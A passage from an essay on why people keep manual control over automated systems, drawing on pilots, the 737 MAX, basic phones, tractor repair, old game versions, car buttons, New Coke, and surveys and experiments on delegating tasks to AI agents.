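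Shared beliefs can still be correct. Trainee doctors know before they operate that tired surgeons make mistakes, and pilots may have learned about skill loss from colleagues who experienced it. But if Hutchins and colleagues are right, reports from a thousand pilots that skills fade can't be counted as independent observations. Flight data avoid this problem. The A320 pilots' views on envelope protection also show that professional culture isn't the whole explanation, because opinions differed with the aircraft pilots flew.

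### Why pilots avoid practice

Many pilots who think practising manual flight is important do little of it. In an IATA survey, 53% of the pilots who answered the relevant question said they never flew approaches with the autopilot, autothrust and flight director all off. Yet about four in five disagreed that practising manual flight was becoming less important.

Airline rules partly determine how much pilots fly manually. In the IATA survey, 57% of pilots in Europe said their airline allowed manual flying without restrictions, compared with 13% in the Middle East and North Africa. Some airlines require autothrust at all times or ban manual flying above 10,000 feet. In Petitt's survey, 69% of pilots said their organisation also had unwritten policies about using automation, and some described managers discouraging practices that the written manual encouraged.

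Pilots also worry about being caught making a small mistake. Airlines record data from each flight, and software flags anything outside set limits, such as a descent that is too fast. A pilot who is out of practice is more likely to exceed a limit while practising. Several pilots told IATA that their airlines used the data to punish people, and one mentioned the stress of being called to the office and given a warning letter. The training managers in the 2025 survey described the same fear.

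Pilots who avoid manual flying because they might do it badly have less chance to improve, so the avoidance can reinforce itself. According to a comment in the 2025 survey, less experienced pilots, who have more to learn, practise less than experienced ones.

Pilots also have better reasons to be cautious about flying by hand. It gives the other pilot more to do, because that pilot has to watch the flight path while handling the radio and setting the instruments. Thirty-seven percent of pilots told IATA that they had at some point been reluctant to disconnect the autopilot, and their reasons included fatigue, poor visibility and busy airspace as well as company policy. Beginners' mistakes are also more dangerous on a passenger flight than in a simulator.

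Low use of manual flying is weak evidence of what pilots want, because it partly depends on what their employers allow and how much trouble pilots expect to get into.

### What regulators advise

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines permit and encourage pilots to practice flying by hand, at least periodically for entire departures and arrivals, and potentially for whole flights. The captain should decide case by case, considering the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. Airlines should avoid blanket rules, such as a ban on manual flying at night, and should not set quotas of manual hours without scientific evidence. The guidance isn't binding, but the FAA lists it as active.

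EASA is more cautious than the FAA. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), which is also not mandatory, encourages pilots to practise manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. It notes that the FAA raises the possibility of extensive manual flying in normal operations, but asks for a careful assessment of the conditions first. It says airlines should describe those conditions in their manuals and tell pilots when they must use automation, for example in congested airspace.

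Both regulators accept that skills need practice and that automation has made flying safer. They differ mainly over how much practice to allow with passengers on board. EASA also advises airlines to use flight data to check whether manual flying leads to larger or more frequent deviations. This is sensible, but it could deter pilots from practising if managers use the same data for discipline. IATA recommends monitoring manual flying in a "non-punitive way", which would let airlines find weaknesses without giving pilots a reason to hide them.

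### The Boeing 737 MAX

People sometimes distrust automation because it has a real fault. The clearest case is a system on the Boeing 737 MAX that most of the plane's pilots had never heard of.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up, so a pilot who responded to strange behaviour by taking manual control would not have stopped it. The reliable way to stop it was to cut power to the stabiliser's electric motor with a pair of switches.

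On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its final report of October 2019 that MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, had repeatedly pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the sensor on this aircraft was wrongly calibrated. Boeing's manuals and training gave pilots no guidance on MCAS, and the investigators found that this made it harder for the crew to respond.

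Investigators also found problems with the crew's manual handling, use of checklists and communication. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew, who also didn't know about MCAS, had met the same fault and used the switches to stop it. Recovery was therefore possible without knowing about the system, but the pilots had to work out what was happening while several alarms sounded and the aircraft kept diving.

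In its final report in September 2020, the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had concealed MCAS from pilots and that the FAA had approved Boeing's request to leave the system out of the manual. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training.

Boeing had told pilots about MCAS by 10 March 2019, but an Ethiopian Airlines MAX still crashed that day after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. Before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required Boeing to make MCAS compare two sensors and to limit how far MCAS could move the nose. Pilots also had to complete new training.

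Attitude surveys could not have revealed this fault, because pilots can't rate a system they don't know they have. The explanations for wanting less automation can also overlap, as they did here. MCAS worked badly, pilots couldn't see what it was doing, and the usual way of taking control didn't turn it off. Better information would have helped pilots understand what MCAS was doing, but Boeing also had to fix the other two problems.

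### What carries over to AI users

Pilots train for the specific type of aircraft they fly, pass regular simulator checks and usually have another pilot beside them. The FAA expects each of them to be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand. By contrast, someone can start using a coding agent without knowing how to program, and could not finish the work if they turned it off.

The worry about lost skill therefore applies most directly to AI users who already have the skill, such as experienced programmers or translators. They can practise more easily than pilots, because writing code by hand doesn't put passengers at risk. But an employer that measures how much code each person produces could discourage practice, much like an airline that punishes small deviations. Beginners, by contrast, may never acquire the skill.

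Pilots' comfort with a very reliable autopilot gives office workers little reason to be comfortable with an AI agent. An autopilot has a limited number of modes and displays the one it is using, yet pilots still report being surprised by it. A language model can respond to the same request in many ways, so it is less predictable, and pilots in the NASA survey ranked predictability second among the qualities of good automation.

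The design of cockpit controls applies better to AI. Pilots can automate the engines and steer themselves, or let the autopilot steer while they choose the heading. AI users could benefit from similar choices, such as letting an agent read their email but not send any. AI users also need to know which system is operating, as pilots do. When OpenAI sent some GPT-4o conversations to another model, the screen still showed GPT-4o, according to campaigners, so users could not judge the system they were actually using. Pilots can have the same difficulty, usually with far higher stakes.

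For people who can't do the work themselves, being able to undo an AI's mistakes is more useful than being able to take over. A pilot has to catch a mistake in time to prevent a crash, but someone whose agent has ruined a document can restore an earlier copy, provided that the software kept one and the agent couldn't delete it.

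## Markets for older and simpler technology

Airlines choose the aircraft and write the rules, so pilots' habits only partly reflect what pilots want. People who buy a phone or subscribe to a game have more freedom, and paying for something takes more commitment than complaining about it online. But older and simpler products are often cheaper, so someone who buys one may have wanted the newer version and been unable to afford it. Choices are most informative when the old and new versions cost about the same.

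### Basic phones

A feature phone makes calls, sends texts and runs few apps or none. Companies sold nearly 210 million of them in 2024, about 15% of all handsets, according to Counterpoint Research's *‘Dumbphones’ are getting smarter and more premium* (2025).

Few of these buyers were rejecting smartphones. The phones cost about $15 each on average, and more than nine in ten went to countries outside North America and Europe. The market is also shrinking, because people in developing countries buy a smartphone when they can. Weaker sales of feature phones helped push global handset shipments down 3% in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026).

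Articles about "dumbphones" are usually about people in rich countries who own a smartphone and want to get away from it. North Americans bought only 1.7 million feature phones in 2024, or roughly one for every 200 people. Europeans bought 12 million, mostly in Central and Eastern Europe. Those totals also include phones bought by older people who never wanted a smartphone, parents choosing a child's first phone and workers who need a spare. For comparison, companies sold 1.17 billion smartphones worldwide in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Global Handset Smartphone Feature Phone Sales Forecast for 88 Countries* (2026).

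Sales figures also don't show whether buyers gave up their smartphones. Someone who carries a basic phone at weekends and a smartphone on weekdays still wants the smartphone's features, but has bought a second device to limit when they can use them.

People can get much the same limit without buying anything. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025), iPhone users installed an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks but left calls and texts working. A comparison group started later. In the first group, average screen time fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day. Participants' attention, mental health and sense of well-being improved.

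News reports often repeat that 91% of participants improved on at least one of those three outcomes, but the comparison between the two groups is much better evidence. If each outcome were equally likely to rise or fall, and the three moved independently, 88% of people would improve on at least one by chance. The outcomes probably move together, which would make the chance figure lower.

Most participants did not keep to the block. Only 57% installed the app, and a quarter went the full two weeks offline, according to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. Ferdinand notes in an article about the trial that those who kept the block on for at least ten days began the study with better mental health and attention than the others, so the results may not apply to people who struggle most with their phones. Participants also knew what the study was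 about. Two weeks after the block ended, the first group's screen time had risen back to 265 minutes, reversing about two-thirds of the reduction.

The motive here is self-restraint. Adrian Ward, one of the researchers, says that 80% of people think they use their phones too much. A better smartphone would worsen their problem because it would be harder to put down. Reactance can't explain this demand either, because these people are paying to lose options. They may accept the loss because they chose it and can still go back to their smartphones.

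### Older tractors and repair software

A farmer can repair most of a 1970s tractor with hand tools. A modern tractor has sensors and computers that control the engine and other systems, and a mechanic often needs software to find a fault or make a new part work. If the tractor breaks down during the harvest, a farmer who waits several days for that software can lose part of the crop.

Deere & Company, the American manufacturer of John Deere tractors, makes the only software that can make every electronic repair to its machines. It gave the full version only to authorised dealers, according to State AG Report's *FTC Secures Settlement with Deere & Company*. Farmers and independent mechanics therefore had to rely on those dealers, which raised costs and waiting times, according to Farm Policy News' *FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers* (2026).

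Farmers sued Deere in 2022, and the company agreed to settle in April 2026. It agreed to pay $99 million and make digital repair tools available for ten years. Deere said the case ended "with no finding of wrongdoing", according to Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* (2026). After legal fees, the payment came to about $395 for each of more than 200,000 farmers. Right-to-repair campaigner Willie Cade calculated that this was less than a typical 500-acre farm pays for one visit from a dealer, according to 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*.

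Deere gave farmers more in a second settlement on 8 July 2026, which ended a lawsuit brought by five states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law. Insurance Journal's *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions* (2026) reports that for ten years farmers and independent mechanics will get the same repair resources as authorised dealers. Deere must share each new tool once more than half of its dealers have access to it. Ferguson (2026), the FTC's chairman, wrote that Deere has until the end of the year to provide the existing resources. They may not be free, since the settlement allows "fair and reasonable" terms, according to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere* (2026).

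These lawsuits are better evidence of what farmers want than auction prices for old tractors are. Buyers may pay a high price because they want a machine they can repair, but they could also be collectors, or farmers who can't afford a new tractor. The farmers in the lawsuits had already bought modern machines and wanted to keep them and be able to repair them themselves, much as programmers choose the strongest model and limit what it may do.

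The motive is repair and ownership, and the settlement makes it possible to test how much that matters. Once farmers can repair recent Deere tractors themselves, those who bought old ones for that reason will need them less, so the prices of old Deere tractors should fall relative to those of other makers' old tractors. If they don't, buyers probably had other reasons, such as a lower price or a dislike of electronics that can fail, even if they can be repaired.

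### Old versions of online games

RuneScape is an online multiplayer game that runs on the servers of its developer, the British company Jagex. Players therefore can't keep the old version when Jagex changes the game, just as users of a chat model can't when its developer changes the model. In 2012 Jagex replaced the game's combat system, and many players objected. The next year Jagex asked players whether they wanted the game back as it had been in August 2007. Hundreds of thousands voted, and Jagex released Old School RuneScape.

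The old version is now much more popular than the modern one. GamesRadar+'s *With a new record 240,000 players online* reports that the modern game had about 30,000 players at a time, one-eighth of Old School's record in the summer of 2025. If all of Old School's players had been on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, that record would have made it the fourth most played game there. One membership has long covered both games, so price doesn't explain the difference.

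Old School's audience has also grown for years. In 2020 it set a record of 157,445 players online at once, according to PC Gamer's *Old School Runescape had 157,445 concurrent players at the weekend*. MeinMMO's *23-year-old MMORPG played more than New World, Throne and Liberty* puts the record at 185,123 in November 2023 and 210,027 about a year later. Dexerto's *Old School RuneScape hits all-time player peak after 12 years* cites a count of 240,756 on 3 August 2025, and MeinMMO's *Successful MMORPG reveals its origin story was languishing in a drawer* (2026) gives a figure of 250,000 by April 2026.

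Everyday use is lower than these records. Several of them came during leagues, temporary contests in which everyone starts a new character under special rules. Another league began in April 2026. But the August 2025 record came on an ordinary Sunday, eleven days after Jagex added a new region to the game.

Old School RuneScape is no longer the game of 2007, because Jagex adds to it constantly, but paying members vote on most proposed additions first. A proposal originally needed 75% of the vote to pass, and Jagex later lowered this to 70%. In 2019 about two-thirds of voters supported a new skill called Warding, which wasn't enough, so Jagex dropped it. A later proposal, Sailing, passed and reached the game in late 2025. Jagex was still holding polls in March 2026, according to the update archive on the Old School RuneScape Wiki (2026).

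A threshold this high favours keeping the game as it is, because just over 30% of voters can block a change that everyone else wants. The company accepts that it will sometimes drop a popular idea, and in return players know that it won't replace the game they like without asking them.

Players of Old School RuneScape seem to want both the old design and the veto over changes. Player counts can't show which matters more, because the old and modern versions differ in combat, graphics and how they make money, as well as in how much say players have. If Jagex gave players of the modern game the same veto and their number stayed at 30,000, the design would look more important.

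World of Warcraft players who wanted the original 2004 version back ran unofficial copies of it for years, and in 2019 the game's owner, Blizzard, released World of Warcraft Classic. Blizzard's parent company reported the largest quarterly rise in subscriptions in the game's history. This is weaker evidence than RuneScape's figures because one subscription covers both versions and Blizzard does not publish how many people play each.

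### Physical buttons in cars

Carmakers have moved many controls from buttons to touchscreens, partly because a screen is cheaper than a set of buttons and the company can update it later. In 2022 the Swedish car magazine Vi Bilägare tested how this affects drivers. Its drivers had time to learn each car's controls, then performed four tasks while driving at 110 km/h on an airfield. They turned on the seat heating, raised the temperature by two degrees and started the defroster; turned on the radio and found a station; reset the trip meter; and dimmed the instruments and switched off the central screen.

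The magazine tested eleven new cars and a 17-year-old Volvo with buttons (*Physical buttons outperform touchscreens in new cars, test finds*, 2022). It repeated the test four years later with ten new cars and a 2016 Volvo (*Touchscreens in cars are moving in the wrong direction*, 2026). The table shows some results from both tests.

| Car | Test | Controls | Seconds for all four jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
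| Volvo V70 (2005) | 2022 | Large, simple buttons | 10.0 |
| Dacia Sandero | 2022 | Touchscreen with few features | 13.5 |
| Volvo C40 | 2022 | Touchscreen | 13.7 |
| Volvo XC60 | 2026 | Touchscreen | 16 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 2022 | Touchscreen for almost everything | 23.5 |
| Volvo V60 (2016) | 2026 | Many small buttons and menus | 28 |
| BMW iX | 2022 | Touchscreen and some buttons | 30.4 |
| MG Marvel R | 2022 | Touchscreen | 44.9 |

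The oldest car, a 2005 Volvo, was the fastest to use. Its driver covered 306 metres while completing the four tasks, compared with 1,372 metres in the MG. But the 2016 Volvo took longer than the Tesla despite having plenty of buttons. The fastest cars had few functions or put the common ones within easy reach. The 2005 Volvo benefited from both its buttons and its simplicity, and the test can't separate their effects.

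Vi Bilägare also concludes that cars are getting worse, because the average distance rose from 756 metres in 2022 to 813 in 2026. That difference is too small to support a trend. The 2022 average covers only the eleven new cars, and without the MG it would have been about 695 metres, so one bad car raised the average by more than it rose between the two tests.

Both tests measured how long the tasks took, not how long drivers looked away from the road. A driver can find a large button by touch but usually has to look at a screen, so the times may understate the advantage of buttons.

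Euro NCAP, the European organisation that gives new cars safety ratings of up to five stars, now favours physical controls for some functions. Under its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a car can earn the points for the indicators, horn, hazard lights, gear selector and emergency call only if each has a physical control. The same applies to full-beam headlights, manual wiper settings and the cruise control speed setting. The driver must be able to find the control by touch and feel it move.

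The rules allow a touchscreen for much of the rest. Temperature and volume controls can be on the screen if they are always visible and at least a centimetre across, and seat heating can be up to two menu steps away. The car needs voice control for choosing a radio station. The rules don't require a button for any of the four tasks in the Swedish test.

Controls are also a small part of the rating. The rating has four stages worth 100 points each, and controls earn at most five of the points for safe driving, one of those stages, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. When Euro NCAP proposed the change, Brogan (2024) reported in *Euro NCAP insists buttons remain for key features* that a car could still get five stars without the buttons. A carmaker may therefore decide that a clean dashboard is worth losing a few points.

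Buttons are the only case here where the old design is measurably safer, at least when it is kept simple. There is much less evidence that people pay for it. Nobody can buy the same car both with and without buttons, so car sales are weak evidence of which version drivers would choose.

### New Coke

On 23 April 1985 the Coca-Cola Company changed the recipe for Coke for the first time in 99 years. It had been losing customers to Pepsi, which was sweeter, so it developed a sweeter Coke and tested it on nearly 200,000 people. In blind tests 55% preferred the new recipe, as Greenwald reported in *Coca-Cola's Big Fizzle* that July. When the company told people which drink was which, the new recipe's lead grew by six points.

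Coke's sales were good at first. TIME's *All Afizz Over the New Coke* (1985) reported that Coke sold 8% more in May than a year earlier, twice its normal growth, though some of what sold was old Coke still on the shelves. In the company's own surveys, three-quarters of the people who had tried New Coke said they would buy it again.

But calls to the company's hotline rose from 400 a day to 1,500, according to The Coca-Cola Company's *New Coke*. Some people stored hundreds of bottles of the old drink, which GPT-4o's users could not do with their model. After 79 days the company brought the old recipe back as Coca-Cola Classic and kept selling the new one alongside it.

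Coca-Cola's tests were right about which taste people preferred, but they did not measure how people would feel if the old drink disappeared. The head of marketing admitted that the company had not made this possibility clear enough to the tasters. The tests also showed 55% preferring the new recipe and 45% the old one. A company that replaces a product on that evidence takes away what nearly half of its customers like better, even if the test is accurate.

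A taste test may also favour the wrong drink, because tasters take only a few sips and a sweetness they enjoy at first can become unpleasant by the end of a can. OpenAI had a comparable problem when it trained GPT-4o on users' immediate reactions to single replies.

Some complaints about New Coke were probably about the change itself. Drinkers said it was less fizzy, but the president of Coca-Cola USA, Brian Dyson, said the carbonation was identical. Gay Mullins, who led the best-known protest group, preferred New Coke in two blind tests but kept campaigning for the old one. In the 1950s, people complained that Coke tasted different in a new, larger bottle, though the drink was the same. A bottler who remembered this told Greenwald that the company had kept selling the smaller bottle, so people who disliked the new one could ignore it.

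People seem to have wanted the old Coke itself, and not only the choice, because few kept buying New Coke once both were on sale. TIME reported later in 1985 that Classic was outselling New Coke six to one in some areas. By 1989 New Coke had 1.4% of the market, while Classic was first for the fourth year in a row, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Classic Coke Best-Selling Soft Drink of '89* (1989). The company stopped making New Coke in 2002. Classic still had 18.5% of the US market for fizzy drinks in 2025, more than twice the share of second-place Dr Pepper, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Coke rival Pepsi climbs up among top US soda brands, besting Sprite* (2026).

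New Coke's taste doesn't seem to explain this. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal asked 100 cola drinkers for their favourite, and only two named New Coke. In a blind test of the same people, it came out slightly ahead of Pepsi and Classic, and some were angry to learn which drink they had picked. They were attached to a name and what it meant to them. The scandal may also have made New Coke embarrassing to buy. Coca-Cola's president overheard someone at his country club say they liked it but would be "damned" if they let the company know.

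The attachment explanation fits New Coke better than it fits any of the four markets above. But a drink only has to be enjoyed, so people lose nothing by choosing one they would rate lower in a blind test, whereas a farmer who chose the worse tractor could lose a harvest.

### Is it nostalgia?

Nostalgia is affection for something from one's own past. If nostalgia explained these markets, buyers should be old enough to remember the original. Demand should also be strong at first and then fade, because old games and gadgets are rarely as good as people remember.

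People who wanted old Coke back had been drinking it until that spring, so their preference was closer to habit than to longing for a distant past, although Dyson thought they "had fallen in love with the memory of old Coke". Nostalgia better describes the demand in 2019, when Coca-Cola made about 500,000 cans of New Coke to promote a television series set in 1985. So many people tried to order the once-hated drink that the company's website crashed. The company had planned a limited run, so nobody knows how long the interest would have lasted.

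Nostalgia can't explain a lawsuit over the repair of new tractors, although farmers may well be fond of the ones they grew up with. The 2005 Volvo's ten-second result doesn't depend on nostalgia either, although drivers who learned on buttons may have found them easier to use. Sales of basic phones to 20-year-olds would be good evidence against nostalgia, since those buyers have had smartphones for their whole adult lives, but the sales figures don't give buyers' ages.

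Old School RuneScape is the best test of whether nostalgia explains the demand, because it has lasted 13 years and keeps setting records. Its audience grew by more than half between 2020 and 2026. Nostalgia for 2007 is a poor explanation for that growth, though it could bring someone back for a few weeks. Some of the growth could still come from former players who returned late.

An 18-year-old who plays Old School RuneScape today was born at about the time Jagex saved the copy of RuneScape that it later revived, but player counts don't show how many players are that young. A little indirect evidence suggests that some players have no memories of the original game. VideoGamer's *Old School RuneScape somehow cracks all-time peak player count* described World of Warcraft Classic players moving to it in 2025. If they were new to RuneScape, they liked an older style of game without being nostalgic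 for this one.

Old School RuneScape has drawn its largest crowds with leagues and new regions, and its members voted to add Sailing. None of these existed in 2007, which counts against nostalgia as the explanation for the game's popularity. Many of these players apparently want a game that developed differently from modern RuneScape, and they are happy for it to change as long as they like the changes.

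## Surveys and experiments on what people keep for themselves

Markets show what people choose, but often not why. Researchers can separate people's motives by asking about each one, or by changing one and keeping everything else the same. Survey answers have no consequences for respondents, so it is easy to answer carelessly. Experiments with real money avoid this problem, but the sums are small and few of the experiments involve an AI system.

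### Which tasks people would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. Each person judged nine tasks, one picked at random from each of nine areas of life. For each task, they imagined an AI system that could do all of it, then said how much they would want it to do.

| Area of life | Examples of tasks | Average answer (0 = none, 4 = all) |
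|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights, planning a commute | 2.40 |
| Communication | Drafting emails, translating | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language, coding | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes, adjusting the heating | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling subscriptions, budgeting | 2.07 |
| Work | Sorting job applicants, claiming expenses | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Tracking medication, planning workouts | 1.95 |
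| Creative work | Writing stories, editing videos | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal, coping with stress | 1.51 |

Mental health stands out, with people wanting no AI at all in 31.8% of answers. Most of the other areas have similar averages, but these hide disagreement. In personal finance, 17.0% wanted the AI to do everything and 18.7% wanted it to do nothing.

People handed over the whole task to this imaginary system in only 15.0% of all answers. If they limited AI only because it isn't good enough, most should have done so. However, an AI that "could do this task" might still do it badly or fail to keep the user's data private, and some people probably answered with the AI they know in mind.

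Everyone in the sample had used AI before, and 54% used language models at least daily. People who avoid AI would probably keep more for themselves.

### Trust and fulfilment

Wheeler and colleagues also estimated how several attitudes related to these answers, holding the others constant. Trust in the AI had the strongest relationship: each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with a score 0.47 points higher on the scale in the table. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with a score 0.08 points lower. The expected difference between someone with no trust and someone with complete trust is therefore about 1.9 points, compared with 0.3 between the least and most worried.

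This seems to support the view that people keep tasks for themselves because they doubt the AI. But the survey measured trust by asking how much people trusted an AI agent to complete the task for them, which is close to asking whether they wanted it to. Someone who thinks a diary should be in their own words might therefore report low trust. The question about fulfilment also misses people who enjoy a task, such as choosing a restaurant, but don't think life would be duller if an AI did it.

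People wanted more automation if they had used AI for the task before or expected to save money. Worry about privacy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for trust and the other factors. Such worry could still matter indirectly, since people who fear that an AI will share their bank details have reason not to trust it.

The researchers asked people who wanted little or no automation why. The answer options would have separated these motives well, because they included the consequences of a mistake, discomfort about sharing information and enjoyment of the task. However, the paper doesn't report how people answered.

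### How often people ask for oversight

People who wanted at least some AI involvement also described how they wanted the AI to do the task. One researcher sorted 2,156 of these answers into categories, and each answer could fall into more than one. In 66.2% of answers, people asked for help, such as suggestions or reminders. In 48.0%, they asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the finished result. In only 8.8%, they explicitly kept the right to review, approve or decide.

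Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps authority over important decisions. Only a few people described this arrangement in their answers. One wanted an AI that arranges appointments to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". At least 39% of the answers asked the AI to carry out the task and didn't mention oversight, even assuming that every request for oversight came from someone who also wanted the AI to act.

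The figure may be low partly because people were asked how the AI should do the task, not when it should stop. Many people probably assume they will see an email before it goes out. Developers, too, mentioned limits on coding agents more often when asked about autonomy.

In about 41% of the answers, people asked for help without asking the AI to carry out the task. This leaves the person in charge, but it isn't bounded autonomy as the researchers describe it, because the AI only advises. Requests also varied by task. People asked for help in 91.9% of answers about emotional distress, but asked the AI to do the task in 76.8% of answers about scheduling appointments. The survey therefore supports the more modest conclusion that many people want help, many want the AI to do the task, and a minority think to ask for the final say.

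Asking people directly, for example whether an AI may pay for a flight before showing it to them, would give a better estimate. The estimate would probably also be higher, because being asked would remind people of what could go wrong.

### What workers want to keep

For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in early 2025 about 844 tasks in their own occupations. They rated how much they would want an AI to do each task if it could do it completely, from one ("not at all") to five ("entirely"). The average rating was above three for 46.1% of the tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

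Workers had strong views, on average, about only a few tasks. Seven percent of tasks averaged four or more, and 6% averaged two or less. Resistance was greatest in art, design and media, where only 17.1% of tasks scored above three. One worker there wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but said "No content creation."

Workers wanted less automation for tasks they enjoyed. The correlation was −0.28, so enjoyment leaves most of the resistance unexplained. Fear of losing a job was also associated with wanting less automation, with a correlation of −0.22.

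The workers also talked about how they imagined using AI, and 28.0% expressed worry or dislike. Of these, 45.0% doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, and 16.3% (less than 5% of all the workers) said it lacked human qualities, a category that included concerns about losing creative control or a say in decisions. As in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, few people raised control without a prompt.

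Workers and 52 AI experts rated how much people and AI would have to collaborate on each task. In the study's best-known result, workers gave a higher rating than experts for 47.5% of the tasks. Shao and colleagues interpret this to mean that workers want more human involvement than is technically necessary.

The question doesn't support that interpretation very well. It was about how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which depends on what AI can do. A worker who thinks an AI will get the figures wrong should say it needs a lot of supervision, even if they would gladly hand the work over. For about a quarter of the tasks, workers thought less collaboration was needed than experts did, which is hard to explain as a general wish for control. Wheeler and colleagues asked about collaboration in almost the same words, so their survey has the same problem.

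Repeating the study would help separate the two explanations, because AI agents have improved a great deal since early 2025. If workers mostly doubted the AI, their ratings should have fallen as they used better agents. If they wanted to stay involved for other reasons, the ratings should have changed much less.

### Who directs a household robot

With most AI products, a more autonomous system also gives more influence to the company that designed it. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) separated autonomy from company influence by describing four versions of the same household robot to 21 participants recruited at an American university. The participants rated, on a five-point scale, how much control they would feel over each version. The table gives the ratings that the study's statistical model predicts.

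| Robot | Acts by itself | Who directs it | Feeling of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered remotely by the user | No | User | 3.4 |
| Taught by the user | Yes | User | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | Yes | Manufacturer | 1.5 |
| Steered remotely by a professional | No | Outside operator | 1.4 |

Letting the robot act by itself lowered the rating by 0.9 points when users were in charge, but made almost no difference when someone else was. This could help explain the anger of GPT-4o's users, who were talking to a model that took no actions but that its company could replace mid-conversation. For participants who trusted the outside operator, the predicted rating for the professional's robot rose to 2.6, about the same as for the robot they had taught themselves.

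The participants also ranked the robots for different jobs. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they tended to prefer the two robots that acted by themselves. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication, their first choice was usually the robot they steered and their last the fully autonomous one. "I only trust myself here," one wrote. Participants wanted more control when a mistake was riskier, so their choices should change if the robot proved reliable.

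Reliability matters less in another of the jobs, playing a board game with the user's ill mother while the user is away. Participants most often chose to steer the robot themselves, and one cared about "which robot best represents me". This participant wanted their mother to feel that she was playing with them, so a robot that merely played perfectly would not satisfy them.

The participants had only watched a short video and read descriptions. Someone who has steered a robot arm through every step of making a sandwich may be more eager to let it act alone. The sample of 21 people, nearly all women and all under 35, is also too small and too narrow to show how common these preferences are. The study is more useful for showing that people can feel in control of a machine that acts by itself, as long as they have told it what to do.

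### Paying to rely on oneself

Wheeler and colleagues asked people how much they would pay, one time, to automate each task. The median answer was $10, but the highest was $200,000, which shows that hypothetical prices can be unreliable. Economists get more reliable answers by making people give up real money.

For *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) had participants, mostly students, take a quiz of ten logic puzzles. Each had an anonymous partner who took a different quiz. Beforehand, participants looked at each question from both quizzes for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that the person taking that quiz would answer it correctly. The payment scheme rewarded honest estimates.

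Each participant then made ten choices between two bets. One paid $20 if the participant answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if the partner answered a different question correctly. The screen showed the participant's own estimates for both. Someone who cared only about money would always choose the bet with the higher estimate.

Suppose a participant gives herself a 50% chance. She bets on herself when she gives her partner a 54% chance, but bets on him when she gives him 60%. She will accept a chance four points worse, but not ten. The researchers take the midpoint, seven points. Seven percent of $20 is $1.40, so she will give up roughly that much to rely on herself.

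The average participant would accept a chance 5.97 points worse, which gives:

- Price of relying on oneself: 0.0597 × $20 = $1.19
- Average value of a chosen bet: 40.2% of the bets paid off, so 0.402 × $20 = $8.04
- Control premium: $1.19 ÷ $8.04 = about 15%

Using the midpoint can assign a premium to someone who never chose the worse bet. When the researchers counted all such people as zero, the average premium fell to $0.62, or about 8%.

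Under that stricter rule, 45 of 69 participants would pay nothing to rely on themselves, and six preferred to rely on their partner. The other 18 would give up $3.02 on average, more than a third of the value of a typical bet. The 8% average therefore comes from a strong preference in about a quarter of the participants.

The experiment also separates a wish for control from overconfidence, which sales and protests can't do. Participants bet on themselves rather than their partner in 59.9% of choices. They would have done so in 50% if they had estimated both people's chances accurately and had no interest in control, and in 56.3% if they had followed only their own estimates. About two-thirds of the extra bets therefore came from people overrating themselves relative to their partner, and about a third from preferring to rely on themselves. Watching someone insist on writing their own code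 likewise won't show whether they think they are better at it than the AI or would accept a worse result to do it themselves.

The gap was larger in the published version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler's *The Control Premium* (2014). People bet on themselves in 64.9% of decisions, while their beliefs justified doing so in 56.4%. The estimated premium was still 8% to 15%.

Participants might bet on themselves because they know less about their partners. To test this, the researchers gave some groups more information, such as the partner's score on an earlier quiz. The average premium per person didn't fall, but in the best-informed group the overall excess of bets on oneself nearly disappeared, partly because a few people often bet on their partners. Uncertainty about the partner may still explain some of the preference.

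The stakes were very low because each choice had only about one chance in 30 of determining what the participant earned. Giving up $1.19 therefore cost about four cents on average. People might be less willing to pay for control if the whole amount were at risk every time.

Other experiments measure how much money being the person who decides is worth to people. A participant acts as a boss, who can choose a project or let an employee choose it. The researchers find the point at which the boss likes both arrangements equally. Each arrangement is also a gamble with known payouts, so they can measure how much guaranteed money the boss would take in place of each gamble. If the gamble with the boss in charge is worth $10 and the other is worth $12, being in charge must be worth the $2 difference.

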